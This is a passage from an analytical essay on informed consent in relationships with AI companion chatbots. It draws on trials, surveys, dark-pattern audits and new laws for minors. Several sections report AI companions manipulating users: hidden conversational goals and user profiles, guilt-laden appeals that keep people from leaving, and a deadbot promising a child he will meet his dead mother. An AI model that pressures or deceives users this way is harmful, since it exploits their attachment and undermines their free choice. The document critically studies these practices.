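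The researchers then interviewed each participant in three stages:

1. For 20 minutes, the participant went through the whole chat history and picked out interesting moments.
2. For 10 minutes, the participant read anonymous extracts from other people's conversations with Day and looked for similarities.
3. For at least 10 minutes, the researchers showed the participant Day's psychological profile of them, its stored memories, its notes on how to handle them and its goals for future conversations. One goal was to explore the roots of a participant's guilt.

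Half the participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. The final stage changed how all 22 saw the conversations. One said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals." Another concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation".

Eleven participants looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had thought Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but that version never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence it. Still, 16 of the 22 continued to credit Day with adapting to them, and people kept saying that it "wanted depth" after seeing its instructions.

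Not everyone valued the information. One participant said, "You don't need to think about how a vacuum cleaner works" to use one. Another worried that he would keep looking for hooks in the conversation. Twelve participants wanted some control, such as the ability to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

This is the most direct evidence here that someone can know a chatbot is an AI and still not know what is steering it. However, the participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. No comparison group reread its chats without seeing the strategy, so rereading may account for some of the change. Researchers set Day's goals, and people might react more strongly to a goal such as selling them a subscription.

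Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", in which users can see a chatbot's workings when they ask. This would suit people who want to know as well as those who would rather not. But the participant who had no clue that Day had goals wouldn't have known to ask about them. A company would at least have to tell Marta at the start that Wren has goals, and where she can read them.

### What people accept if users are informed

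In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people answered a survey and received briefing materials with arguments on each side. They then discussed 38 proposals in small groups over a weekend, questioned experts and answered the survey again. Another 1,108 people took both surveys without the discussions.

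Some proposals depended on disclosure. Democracy Technologies heard a group discuss whether users should be able to use chatbots however they like, "including romantic relationships", as long as they are informed. The first speaker had no problem with this. Another found the idea creepy but thought it might be less harmful than prostitution.

Participants in Meta's public forums agreed that chatbots can be human-like if people are informed, according to Sumability's *Meta Pioneers Innovative Public Forums to Democratize AI Governance*, a summary of Meta's announcement. But fewer than half in each country agreed that people would feel less lonely with chatbots, except in Spain after the discussions.

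The poll supports human-like design only if users are informed, and it can't show whether a label is enough to inform them. The participants had briefing materials, a weekend of discussion and experts to question before they gave their final answers. If people need all that to form a considered opinion about chatbots in general, one line at the top of a chat is unlikely to inform Marta as well.

A chatbot could supply some of the discussion at much lower cost. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models, most of them about proposals from this poll or from three others on US politics. Among those who discussed the chatbot proposals, about 44% said the conversation had changed their views, and opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the original poll. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the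 models' influence was broadly beneficial. The result is less reassuring if a company wants users to accept its chatbot's design, because it shows how readily a conversation can change what they find acceptable.

### Whether a disclosure should say that a chatbot can't feel

A request for consent has to be truthful. A company can check most of what it tells users about its own product, but some draft laws would also require it to make claims about consciousness. Frei and Sparzynski report that North Carolina's proposed Senate Bill 624 would require companies to say that a companion is not human or sentient, that it is a statistical model designed to mimic conversation, and that it doesn't experience emotions such as love or have personal preferences. Users would have to acknowledge that they understand the companion's nature.

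Supporters of such statements can point out that many people mistakenly believe AI systems have feelings, and that this belief does harm. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. One of their participants said, "I just hurt this AI's feelings, I need to make up for it." Monti and colleagues cite a study in which some Replika users neglected their own needs to look after what they thought the chatbot needed.

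Companies also encourage the mistake. Replika's website has advertised a companion "who cares", and Frei and Sparzynski argue that users need to hear that companions lack consciousness because advertisements often suggest otherwise. Luccioni and Marcus, in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, use "overattribution" for the mistake of ascribing a mental life to machines that have none. On this view, a disclosure that hedged would mislead people by suggesting that the companion might have a mental life.

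The argument against telling users that a system is "not sentient" is that the company would be stating as fact something it can't check. There is no agreed theory of consciousness and no test that could settle the matter, and philosophers still debate what moral status, if any, such systems have. Luccioni and Marcus were writing about GPT-4 and Bard, which are now old systems, but a law would require the same statement for systems that nobody has built yet.

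A user can understand the claim that the companion feels nothing without believing it. If the acknowledgement amounts to accepting that claim, someone who thinks the question is open would have to endorse a view she doesn't hold to use the product.

The statements also differ in how certain they are. "Not human" is plainly true. "A statistical model designed to mimic conversation" is a fair description of how developers build these systems, but doesn't by itself show that they feel nothing. New York's wording, "unable to feel human emotion", is narrower than "not sentient" and could be true even of a system that had other kinds of feelings. The claim about preferences is hard to assess. Day changed the subject when it got "bored", and whether that counts as a preference depends on what "preference" means.

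The mistake matters, but a company can correct most of it without taking a position on consciousness. The participant who felt guilty was responding to Day's hurt tone, and a company knows a good deal about why its chatbot writes in such a tone. Wren's disclosure could read:

> Wren may say that it misses you. We designed it to write like an affectionate friend, and it could write this without feeling anything, so what it says about its feelings isn't evidence that it has them. We know of no good evidence that it does.

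This gives Marta a reason to doubt the messages that are most likely to mislead her, and the company can defend every sentence. If she lay awake worrying that Wren was lonely, a flat denial would probably reassure her more. But the company could address that worry with another fact about the product, for example that Wren does nothing between conversations, if that is true.

### A specimen test of understanding

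A companion app could check understanding much as a therapist does, by asking one question about each of the four things Marta needs to know.

| Question | An answer that would pass |
|---|---|
| Who writes Wren's messages? | Software does. No person writes them, even if Wren says so |
| If you told Wren late at night that you were in danger, what would happen? | It would show me a helpline number. Nobody would come, so I would have to call someone myself |
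| Wren says it misses you and suggests a voice call that costs extra. Why might it write that? | The company earns money if I upgrade. The message doesn't show that Wren missed me |
| What could a year of daily conversations do to you? | It might make me less lonely or more so, and I might find it hard to stop. Nobody knows much about the long run |

The right answers would vary with the product. Marta should type her own answers, because people can guess at multiple-choice questions. Two of the questions describe situations because she might recite that Wren is an AI without understanding what that means for her. If she got one wrong, the app could explain that point and ask again instead of locking her out. Another language model could mark the answers, with people checking a sample. Wren shouldn't mark them, since it might coax her towards a pass.

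The test leaves out whether Wren has feelings because there is no agreed answer to mark against. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked people whether AI can experience feelings or emotions, on a scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely", which is a sensible way to find out what they believe.

It would be easier to test the disclosure on a few hundred new users than on everybody. If a third of them thought Wren would send an ambulance, the company would know it had to rewrite the text. Most people wouldn't have to take a test, but the company wouldn't know whether Marta in particular had understood.

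If Marta passed, the company would have fair evidence that she had taken in the main facts and could apply them to an example. It wouldn't know whether she would remember them at two in the morning or feel able to stop using Wren, and she might still grow attached to it. Weizenbaum's secretary could have said who wrote ELIZA's messages, and Monti and colleagues would probably have passed the whole test. But the question about danger would be worth asking even if the test achieved nothing else, because someone who wrongly expects Wren to send help may not call for it herself.

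## Emotional dependence and whether the choice stays free

Suppose Marta passed the test in January. She knew that no person wrote Wren's messages, that the company earned more if she stayed, and that she might find it hard to stop. By the end of March she was talking to Wren for an hour every night, and she cried when the app went down for a weekend. She hadn't thought of cancelling. Does her consent from January still count?

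One doubt is whether she understood in January what being attached to a chatbot would be like. Even if she knew that people become attached to them, she may not have been able to picture it without having experienced it.

The other doubt is whether her choice is free. By March she knows what Wren is like, which would normally make her decision to keep talking count for more as consent. But her decision may count for less if she has become emotionally dependent, relying on Wren for support so heavily that she is distressed without it or finds it hard to stop. How much less depends on how common such dependence is, how strong it is, and whether the chatbot causes it.

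### Three trials of daily use

In three randomised trials, researchers followed people through several weeks of regular chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues varied the voice and topic of conversations with ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano compared using Replika with playing word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with the person using it (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

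| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 981 | 1,820 | 155 |
| Use | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days |
| What the researchers assigned | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and personal, impersonal or free topics | One of five levels of relationship-seeking, emotional or political topics, and memory or none | Replika or word games |
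| Comparison without a chatbot | None | None, though a separate group had only one session | The word games |
| Main sign of attachment | A questionnaire on emotional dependence | Sadness each week that the conversations were over | Whether people carried on after the trial |

After four weeks, the people in Fang and colleagues' trial were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of chatbots' effects, because every participant used one, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, after adjusting for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to spend more time, so heavy use may have made people dependent, people who were becoming dependent may have used it more, or a bad month may have led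 to both. The associations were also small, and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers assigned voices and topics at random. For a given amount of use, people who talked to either voice reported less dependence than people who typed, and people with personal topics reported less than people who could discuss anything. This is the opposite of what we would expect if intimacy increases dependence. However, the engaging voice led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day, against four for text), and adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison when the voice itself affects that time. The advantage of the voices also faded among people who used them most.

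*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from OpenAI and MIT, reports that 2,539 people joined this trial, so well over half didn't complete it. The researchers also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, using software to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence without anyone reading them. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode hardly ever showed such signs, but a few showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. Over time the rates mostly stayed level or fell, though a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives was responsible. If strong attachment is concentrated in a few people, we can learn little about Marta from an average over a thousand volunteers.

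The people in the trial gave explicit informed consent, and those who finished got $100. For ordinary users, Phang and colleagues describe privacy safeguards and a pop-up survey that people could ignore. These researchers work at a company that could experiment on such users, but they did not do so, partly because they believe people should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to it first. A similar rule would have protected Carl, the man whose chatbot company might secretly give him a more flattering version.

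Kirk and colleagues have the best evidence on whether design causes attachment. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, they found a change to its internal activity that made it express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the person. They added or subtracted this change to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned participants to them.

People with the warm versions scored about six points higher, out of 100, on "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People assigned emotional topics ended the month marginally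 worse off emotionally than people who discussed politics.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, which can diverge, as they do in addiction. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. Because the researchers sorted everybody into one of four groups, small changes may have been enough to put someone in this one. Being sad when something ends is also very different from being unable to stop.

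After a month in the trial, people with the warm versions were more inclined to see their AI as a friend and to believe that AI systems are conscious. Marta's use of Wren could therefore weaken the understanding she showed in January, which is a further problem for consent given on the first day.

The trial that compared Replika with word games is the most reassuring. After 21 days, the Replika users did not differ significantly from the players in loneliness, social health or their relationships. In a survey four weeks later, 14 of 65 Replika users (22%) said they had kept using it after the trial, while 40 of 65 players (62%) said they had kept playing. This suggests that most people who are given a companion can stop using it.

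Continued use is an odd measure of dependence, since someone can do a crossword every day because she enjoys it and stop without distress. The Replika users hadn't sought a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which ruled out much of what brings people close. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also have missed modest effects.

One difference was that the Replika users reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, support or company in the first two weeks. Guingrich and Graziano call this a desire to connect socially, but a person whose needs weren't being met might give the same answers, so it isn't necessarily a healthy sign.

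The trials conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Kirk and colleagues compared one kind of AI with another, so they can show that an AI's warmth makes people sadder to lose it, but not how those people would have fared without AI. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with another pastime, but they tested only one companion on a small group. Fang and colleagues have some evidence about voices and topics, but they can show only that dependence and heavy use go together, not whether one causes the other.

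People may also become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. None of these studies lasted as long as Marta's three months with Wren.

### People who chose a companion

Studies of existing users come closer to Marta's situation, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, for example when they leave important judgments to the AI. At least one sign of it appeared in 63% of the conversations,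 though only about one in ten user messages contained any. Signs of harm, recorded separately, appeared in 10.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance did not always come with harm, but recurring patterns of it often did. They therefore recommend that companies respond to repeated and combined signs instead of single ones. A transcript can show that a woman asked Replika what to do about her marriage, but not whether she also asked her sister. Half of the chat histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, so they can't show how reliance developed.

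Some of what users feel for a chatbot may come from habits they bring with them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, the users were coming to see it much as they saw their own companions. So a company that builds a restrained chatbot can't assume that nobody will become attached to it.

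Attachment isn't necessarily bad for people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes effects that depend heavily on context, and warns users not to assume that what feels good now will be good for them in the long run. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compares companions to the people we turn to for comfort and for the security to get on with our lives, though he says the evidence for the second role is tentative. He cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. He thinks companies should keep the features that support users and remove those that exploit their attachment, particularly when users try to leave.

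### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before closing the app in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A company can easily detect these farewells, so it can hardly claim not to know that the user wants to leave.

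They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never used an emotional appeal to keep the user. The other five did so in 37% of their replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the companion would suffer alone. In a few, the character described physically holding the user back.

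This is good evidence of what the apps can produce after a short chat. It doesn't show how often real users get such replies, because the users were simulated. Members of the public create characters on Character.AI, so the company may not have written all the pleading, though it decides whether to allow it.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. When the companion replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When its reply included "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four appeals also kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The extra messages were linked to curiosity or anger, not to enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept talking after an appeal, about three-quarters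 repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

Eighty seconds is a small loss of freedom, and everyone had a prominent button for ending the conversation. But these people had known the companion for only a quarter of an hour. Guilt had no detectable effect on them, whereas Marta might well feel guilty after three months. In his later paper, De Freitas makes the still untested prediction that such appeals will hold attached users for longer, because leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

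Companies also have a commercial reason to stop making these appeals. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the appeals made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

A manipulative farewell is one example of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would otherwise not make. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) reports 276 dark patterns in five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For the full study, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a researcher followed a script through each app, from first opening it to buying and cancelling a subscription, and other team members annotated the recordings. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent.

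When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, the app prompts her to start another with a similar character. Linky doesn't distinguish between messages from AI characters and messages that humans may have sent. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a score and unlock features as it rises. When a user says she will stop using an app, the character often expresses hurt or confusion and asks her to explain herself.

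The total of 276 dark patterns is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't apply the same procedure to a shopping app or an ordinary game, and finding a pattern doesn't show that it works. AI Accountability Lab treats the patterns as sufficient evidence of what the designers intended. But Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern as a design that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended, so the count alone can't show intent.

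### Changes after the user has agreed

Marta agreed to talk to Wren as it was in January. If the company changes Wren in April, she may be talking to something she never agreed to, and the more attached she is, the harder it will be for her to refuse the changed version.

In 2023 Replika stopped offering erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology. According to De Freitas's 2026 paper, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health after the change. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, so the posts can't show how most users felt.

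In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut most users off from its predecessor, GPT-4o. After an outcry it brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in January 2026 it said it would retire the model for good on 13 February. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now “significant social events”* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, in which users grieved for the model much as they would for a friend.

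Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people with AI partners, mostly on ChatGPT, through Reddit posts, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Participants found changes made by the company more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some wrote new instructions to restore their companions or moved them to another company's model. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI had described GPT-4o's manner as "overly flattering or agreeable", so some of what people missed may have been behavior that OpenAI considered a fault.

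A companion's owner can also change. Suppose Wren's maker went bankrupt and sold the app and its users' chats at auction. Wren might write just as before, but a company Marta had never dealt with would hold everything she had told Wren.

The table sets out what a fresh request for consent would have had to ask in each case.

| Change | What the company would have had to ask | What someone who said no should get |
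|---|---|---|
| Replika stops erotic role-play | Whether she wants to go on with a companion that has the same name and memories but will turn down erotic role-play, which may feel like rejection | A copy of her chats and a refund for the time she has left |
| ChatGPT replaces GPT-4o | Whether she wants to talk to a different model, and whether it should use her saved history to imitate the old one | Her history and instructions in a form she can take elsewhere, and time to say goodbye |
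| Wren gets a new owner (an invented case) | Whether the named buyer may have her past chats and for what purposes, and separately whether she wants to talk to a companion that the buyer runs | Deletion of her chats before the transfer |

None of these requests would let users veto the change. A company may stop offering a product, sometimes for good safety reasons. Users can refuse the new companion, but their refusal doesn't oblige the company to keep the old model running.

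An attached user may also agree to almost anything to avoid losing her companion, so the request about a new owner needs two parts. Marta should be able to keep talking to Wren without letting the buyer train models on her old chats or use them for advertising. The buyer would still need some of the chats for Wren to remember her, and she could allow only that use. The company should ask before the auction, so that bidders know what they are paying for, and treat silence as a refusal.

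OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back for paying users has a similar problem, because a user who has just lost a companion is in a poor position to decide what it is worth to her. Charging for an old model isn't wrong in itself, since running it costs money.

According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no platform has deliberately designed endings for its users. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of the paper's proposals on OpenAI's forum, recommends notice of changes, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable chat exports. It also advises companies to help users move on to other activities and relationships, instead of repeatedly trying to bring back an earlier version of the chatbot. These steps would make a loss easier to bear, but the company would still have to ask users whether they want what comes next.

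### Renewing and withdrawing consent

Even if Wren never changed, there would be reason to ask Marta again whether she wants to continue. Friends move away, quarrel or get bored with each other, which gives them a chance to think about whether they want to go on. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that AI companions may do harm because relationships with them have no natural endpoint. This is a hypothesis, but a company could easily give users a similar chance to reflect. It might ask after the first month and then twice a year, since people would soon learn to dismiss a more frequent question without reading it. The company should ask in plain words itself, because Marta would find it harder to say no if Wren asked.

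If Marta is dependent, she will probably say yes, so it would help to compare that answer with one she gave in January. When she signed up, the app could have asked what would worry her, and she might have said giving up her Friday evenings with friends or talking to Wren for more than half an hour a day. In March the company could show her the January answer next to her actual use. Pendse and colleagues' advance directive for mental health crises relies on the same idea, that people can give useful instructions while they are well.

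Marta might reply that she has changed her mind, and that half an hour was a guess she made before she met Wren. She could be right, so her January answer shouldn't bind her. It only makes her more likely to notice the change.

Withdrawing consent should be at least as easy as giving it. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial could press a button to report harm and end the conversation. When the trial finished, the researchers explained its purpose and gave them information about relationships with AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI even though it took extra time. Among people with the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 3.5% or fewer for each of the other versions. A company shouldn't make its companions curt to avoid manipulation. The plain farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which wished people "a calm and peaceful day" and didn't try to keep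 them talking, seems about right.

Withdrawing consent also has to cover what the company does with a person's data. AI Accountability Lab found that Replika's privacy policy described marketing as based on consent, and later as something users could opt out of. Users who never opted in have not given any consent they could withdraw, and the lab argues that this inconsistency would make the consent invalid under European data protection law.

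### Whether dependence invalidates consent

One argument would make all of this irrelevant. Consent is valid only if a person is free to refuse. By the end of March, Marta can't refuse Wren, or would find it unbearable to do so. Her nightly conversations are therefore not consensual, whatever she agreed to in January.

Distress at stopping can't be enough to invalidate consent, because people validly consent to many things that are hard to give up. A woman ten years into a happy marriage couldn't leave it without great distress, but nobody concludes that she stays against her will. People drink coffee every morning knowing they will get a headache if they stop. Most of us think adults can consent to drinking wine even though it is addictive. A patient can agree to a drug she will have to come off slowly, if her doctor tells her so and helps her do it.

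The argument wrongly assumes that if something is hard to refuse, a person isn't free to refuse it. Faden and Beauchamp's definition of informed consent requires that a person be substantially free of control by others. Marta's fondness for Wren isn't control by others, but it can become a means of control if the company deliberately creates it or uses it to get what it wants from her. Three things would make her case objectionable in a way that the marriage and the coffee are not.

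The first is a concealed risk. The patient's consent covers her dependence on the drug because the doctor told her about it. If Wren's maker knew from its records that many nightly users try to stop and fail, and said nothing, Marta's agreement in January didn't cover what happened to her. A company with no such records could still tell people that warmer versions of another AI left users sadder to lose it after a month and didn't measurably improve their health.

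It is harder to say when design for retention is objectionable, because every business wants its customers back. I​t is objectionable when a feature keeps people using the product without making it better for them, as the appeals in the farewell experiment seem to do. A company needn't have planned this. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on what people prefer in single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. But once a company learns that a feature keeps people using the product without benefiting them, it is responsible if it leaves the feature in place. A fair test is whether the company would be willing to explain the feature to its users, and few would want to tell them that Wren begs them to stay because this adds about a minute to each visit.

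The third is a blocked exit. Rebecca couldn't have her father's deadbot deactivated because he had prepaid for twenty years. The comparison with love counts against the companies here. A man who tells his wife that he can't live without her, or stands in the doorway when she tries to leave, is putting improper pressure on her, however much she loves him. A companion that writes "Please don't leave, I need you!" puts similar pressure on a user, and the company has no good evidence that the companion actually needs the user.

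Someone who accepts the argument from dependence could reply that a few people will lose control even of a product that doesn't deceive users or make it hard to leave. That is true of wine and probably of companions. Such a person keeps acting against her own considered view. If she has deleted the app three times and reinstalled it before midnight each time, her use tonight is poor evidence that she consents.

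The company shouldn't necessarily cut her off, since the reactions to the Replika and GPT-4o changes suggest that this could hurt her badly. It should help her stop in the way she chooses. Meanwhile, it shouldn't treat her return each night as permission for anything new, such as a higher price or an experiment on her companion's personality.

Most attached users are probably not like her, and the evidence gives no reason to tell them that they no longer choose their relationships. The people in Lee and colleagues' study would surely resent being told so, since they disliked even being called "users", a word they felt diminished their relationships.

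So Marta's agreement can still count at the end of March, even though she cried during the outage, if the company told her what it knew, hasn't changed Wren in ways that matter to her and lets her leave when she says goodbye. It would be different if she had told Wren every night for two weeks that she wanted to stop, and Wren had persuaded her to stay each time.

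## Children, people with impaired judgment, and people who never chose the conversation

Marta, who became attached to her companion Wren, is at least an adult who can consider what it is doing to her and decide whether to carry on. An eight-year-old can't do that, and neither can some adults with dementia or in a crisis. Other people could decide for themselves, but end up talking to an AI because somebody else switched it on.

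### Competence for one decision at one time

A person can be competent to make one decision but not another, so the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, tests competence for a particular decision at the time the person has to make it. She passes if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Others must presume she is competent until they have evidence that she isn't, and an unwise choice isn't enough evidence by itself.

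Ruth, a hypothetical 84-year-old with dementia, lives in a care home. She can decide whether she wants a robotic pet on her lap, because she mostly needs to know whether she likes it. She probably can't decide whether a company may keep recordings of her conversations for five years. She might manage a moderately difficult question at ten in the morning but not at six in the evening, when she is tired and confused, so her daughter should ask in the morning.

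If Ruth can't make a decision, a proxy such as her daughter may be able to give permission for her, based on what Ruth would have wanted or, if nobody knows, what would be best for her. Doctors and researchers should still ask Ruth for whatever agreement she can give, and take a refusal seriously. The Belmont Report says researchers should honour the objections of people who can't consent, unless the study offers a therapy they can't get elsewhere.

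US rules for research on children work in much the same way. A parent gives permission, and a child who is old enough gives assent, which the rules define as affirmative agreement. Failing to object doesn't count, so this is more demanding than assent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense of going along with something. But parents can't ordinarily volunteer a healthy child for a risky study that won't benefit her.

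Children also become competent gradually. Since the Gillick case in 1985, English law has let a child under sixteen consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough.

### An eight-year-old and his mother's deadbot

In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's stories, Sam is eight. His mother, Anna, has been ill since he was four, and his parents have hidden from him how serious the illness is. Before she dies, Anna uploads her messages, photographs and recordings to an app called Paren't and corrects the deadbot's answers and stories. After the funeral, Sam's father, John, tells him that his mum has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he wants.

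Sam talks to the deadbot more and more. John assumes it is helping and doesn't notice that some of its replies confuse Sam. When Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, the deadbot corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts describing how they will soon meet in person.

Both parents gave permission, but they weren't well placed to judge what was best for Sam. Anna wanted to stay in his life, John was grieving too, and there is hardly any research on children who grieve with the help of AI.

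Nobody asked eight-year-old Sam for his assent, and it wouldn't have meant much if they had, because a child his age who hears that his mother is available online will say yes. To assent to what was really on offer, Sam would have had to know that his mother, Anna, was dead and that software was writing the messages. Even if someone had told him this, he might not have kept believing it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite Sherry Turkle's finding that children treat interactive toys as "alive enough" to love, and other research in which young children tended to believe that the mind survives death.

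They conclude that being open about the technology isn't enough to protect children, and that deadbot services should admit only adults, although they want more research on the exact age. This seems right for Sam. Recordings of Anna telling him stories would give him some of the same comfort without the risk of his being promised a visit. The rule is harder on a sixteen-year-old who knows exactly what a deadbot is. She would have to wait only two years, but she might want it most during that time.

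### Teenagers who use companions

Minnesota's attorney general reported in 2025 that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, puts the share who use them at three in four, in a statement published by the New York State Senate. The difference may depend on whether a survey counts someone who tried a companion once. The far smaller group of daily users matters more here.

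Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. The posts described companions as comforting and as a way to explore identity or rehearse relationships. They also described dependence, less contact with other people and trouble at school. Some users complained that a character had turned romantic or sexual against their wishes. Users who knew the companion was artificial could still feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it.

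The posts can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for words to do with attachment, distress and overuse. The researchers also used a language model to guess which posters were between 13 and 17 from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams, and nobody checked anyone's age. The study is better evidence of the kinds of trouble teenagers get into. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that the features that make companions supportive, such as constant availability, can also make teenagers vulnerable, which makes it hard for a law to remove the harm without also removing the comfort.

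### Laws for minors in California, New York and China

Legislators can require companies to get a parent's permission, check users' ages, or remove features for minors. California's governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July. The table compares all three, using the text of the two state laws from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) for China's rules.

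| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027, but most duties start on 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 15 July 2026 |
| Which chatbots | Those that can meet a user's social needs, including some general ones | Most generative AI that holds a conversation, except tools limited to purposes such as customer service | Only services for continuing emotional interaction |
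| Relationships with minors | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent romance, claims of emotion and encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally | The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, has human emotions or has a relationship with the user | No virtual relatives or partners |
| What parents can decide | Whether to relax the limits on memory, notifications and time, and whether a child under 16 may use the chatbot at all | Nothing, since the bans apply whatever parents want | Whether a child under 14 may use other companion services, which characters to block and how much a child may spend |
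| Age | Companies must check ages or treat everyone as a child | Companies must check ages before offering the banned features to anyone | Companies must identify minors and put them in a "minor mode" |

Sam's conversations with his mother's deadbot would probably break the rules in China, New York and California, even though both his parents agreed to them. China bans virtual relatives for minors. New York bans suggestions that the chatbot is a living person, and California requires companies to take reasonable measures against claims that the chatbot is human or can feel.

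New York's act is the strictest about design. According to Fox Rothschild, it makes New York the first US state to prohibit some companion features for minors outright. The twelve prohibited features include flattery, the chatbot's "personal opinions" and unprompted questions about feelings. Some evidence supports the ban on flattery. The California committee cites a study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and in which a single flattering conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. The study wasn't specifically about teenagers, but there is no obvious reason they would be less susceptible.

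Employers and technology companies objected that the New York bill was too broad. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued that an earlier version would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. This seems exaggerated, because a homework assistant can explain fractions without flattering a child or acting as a friend. But the boundaries are unclear. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the act raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

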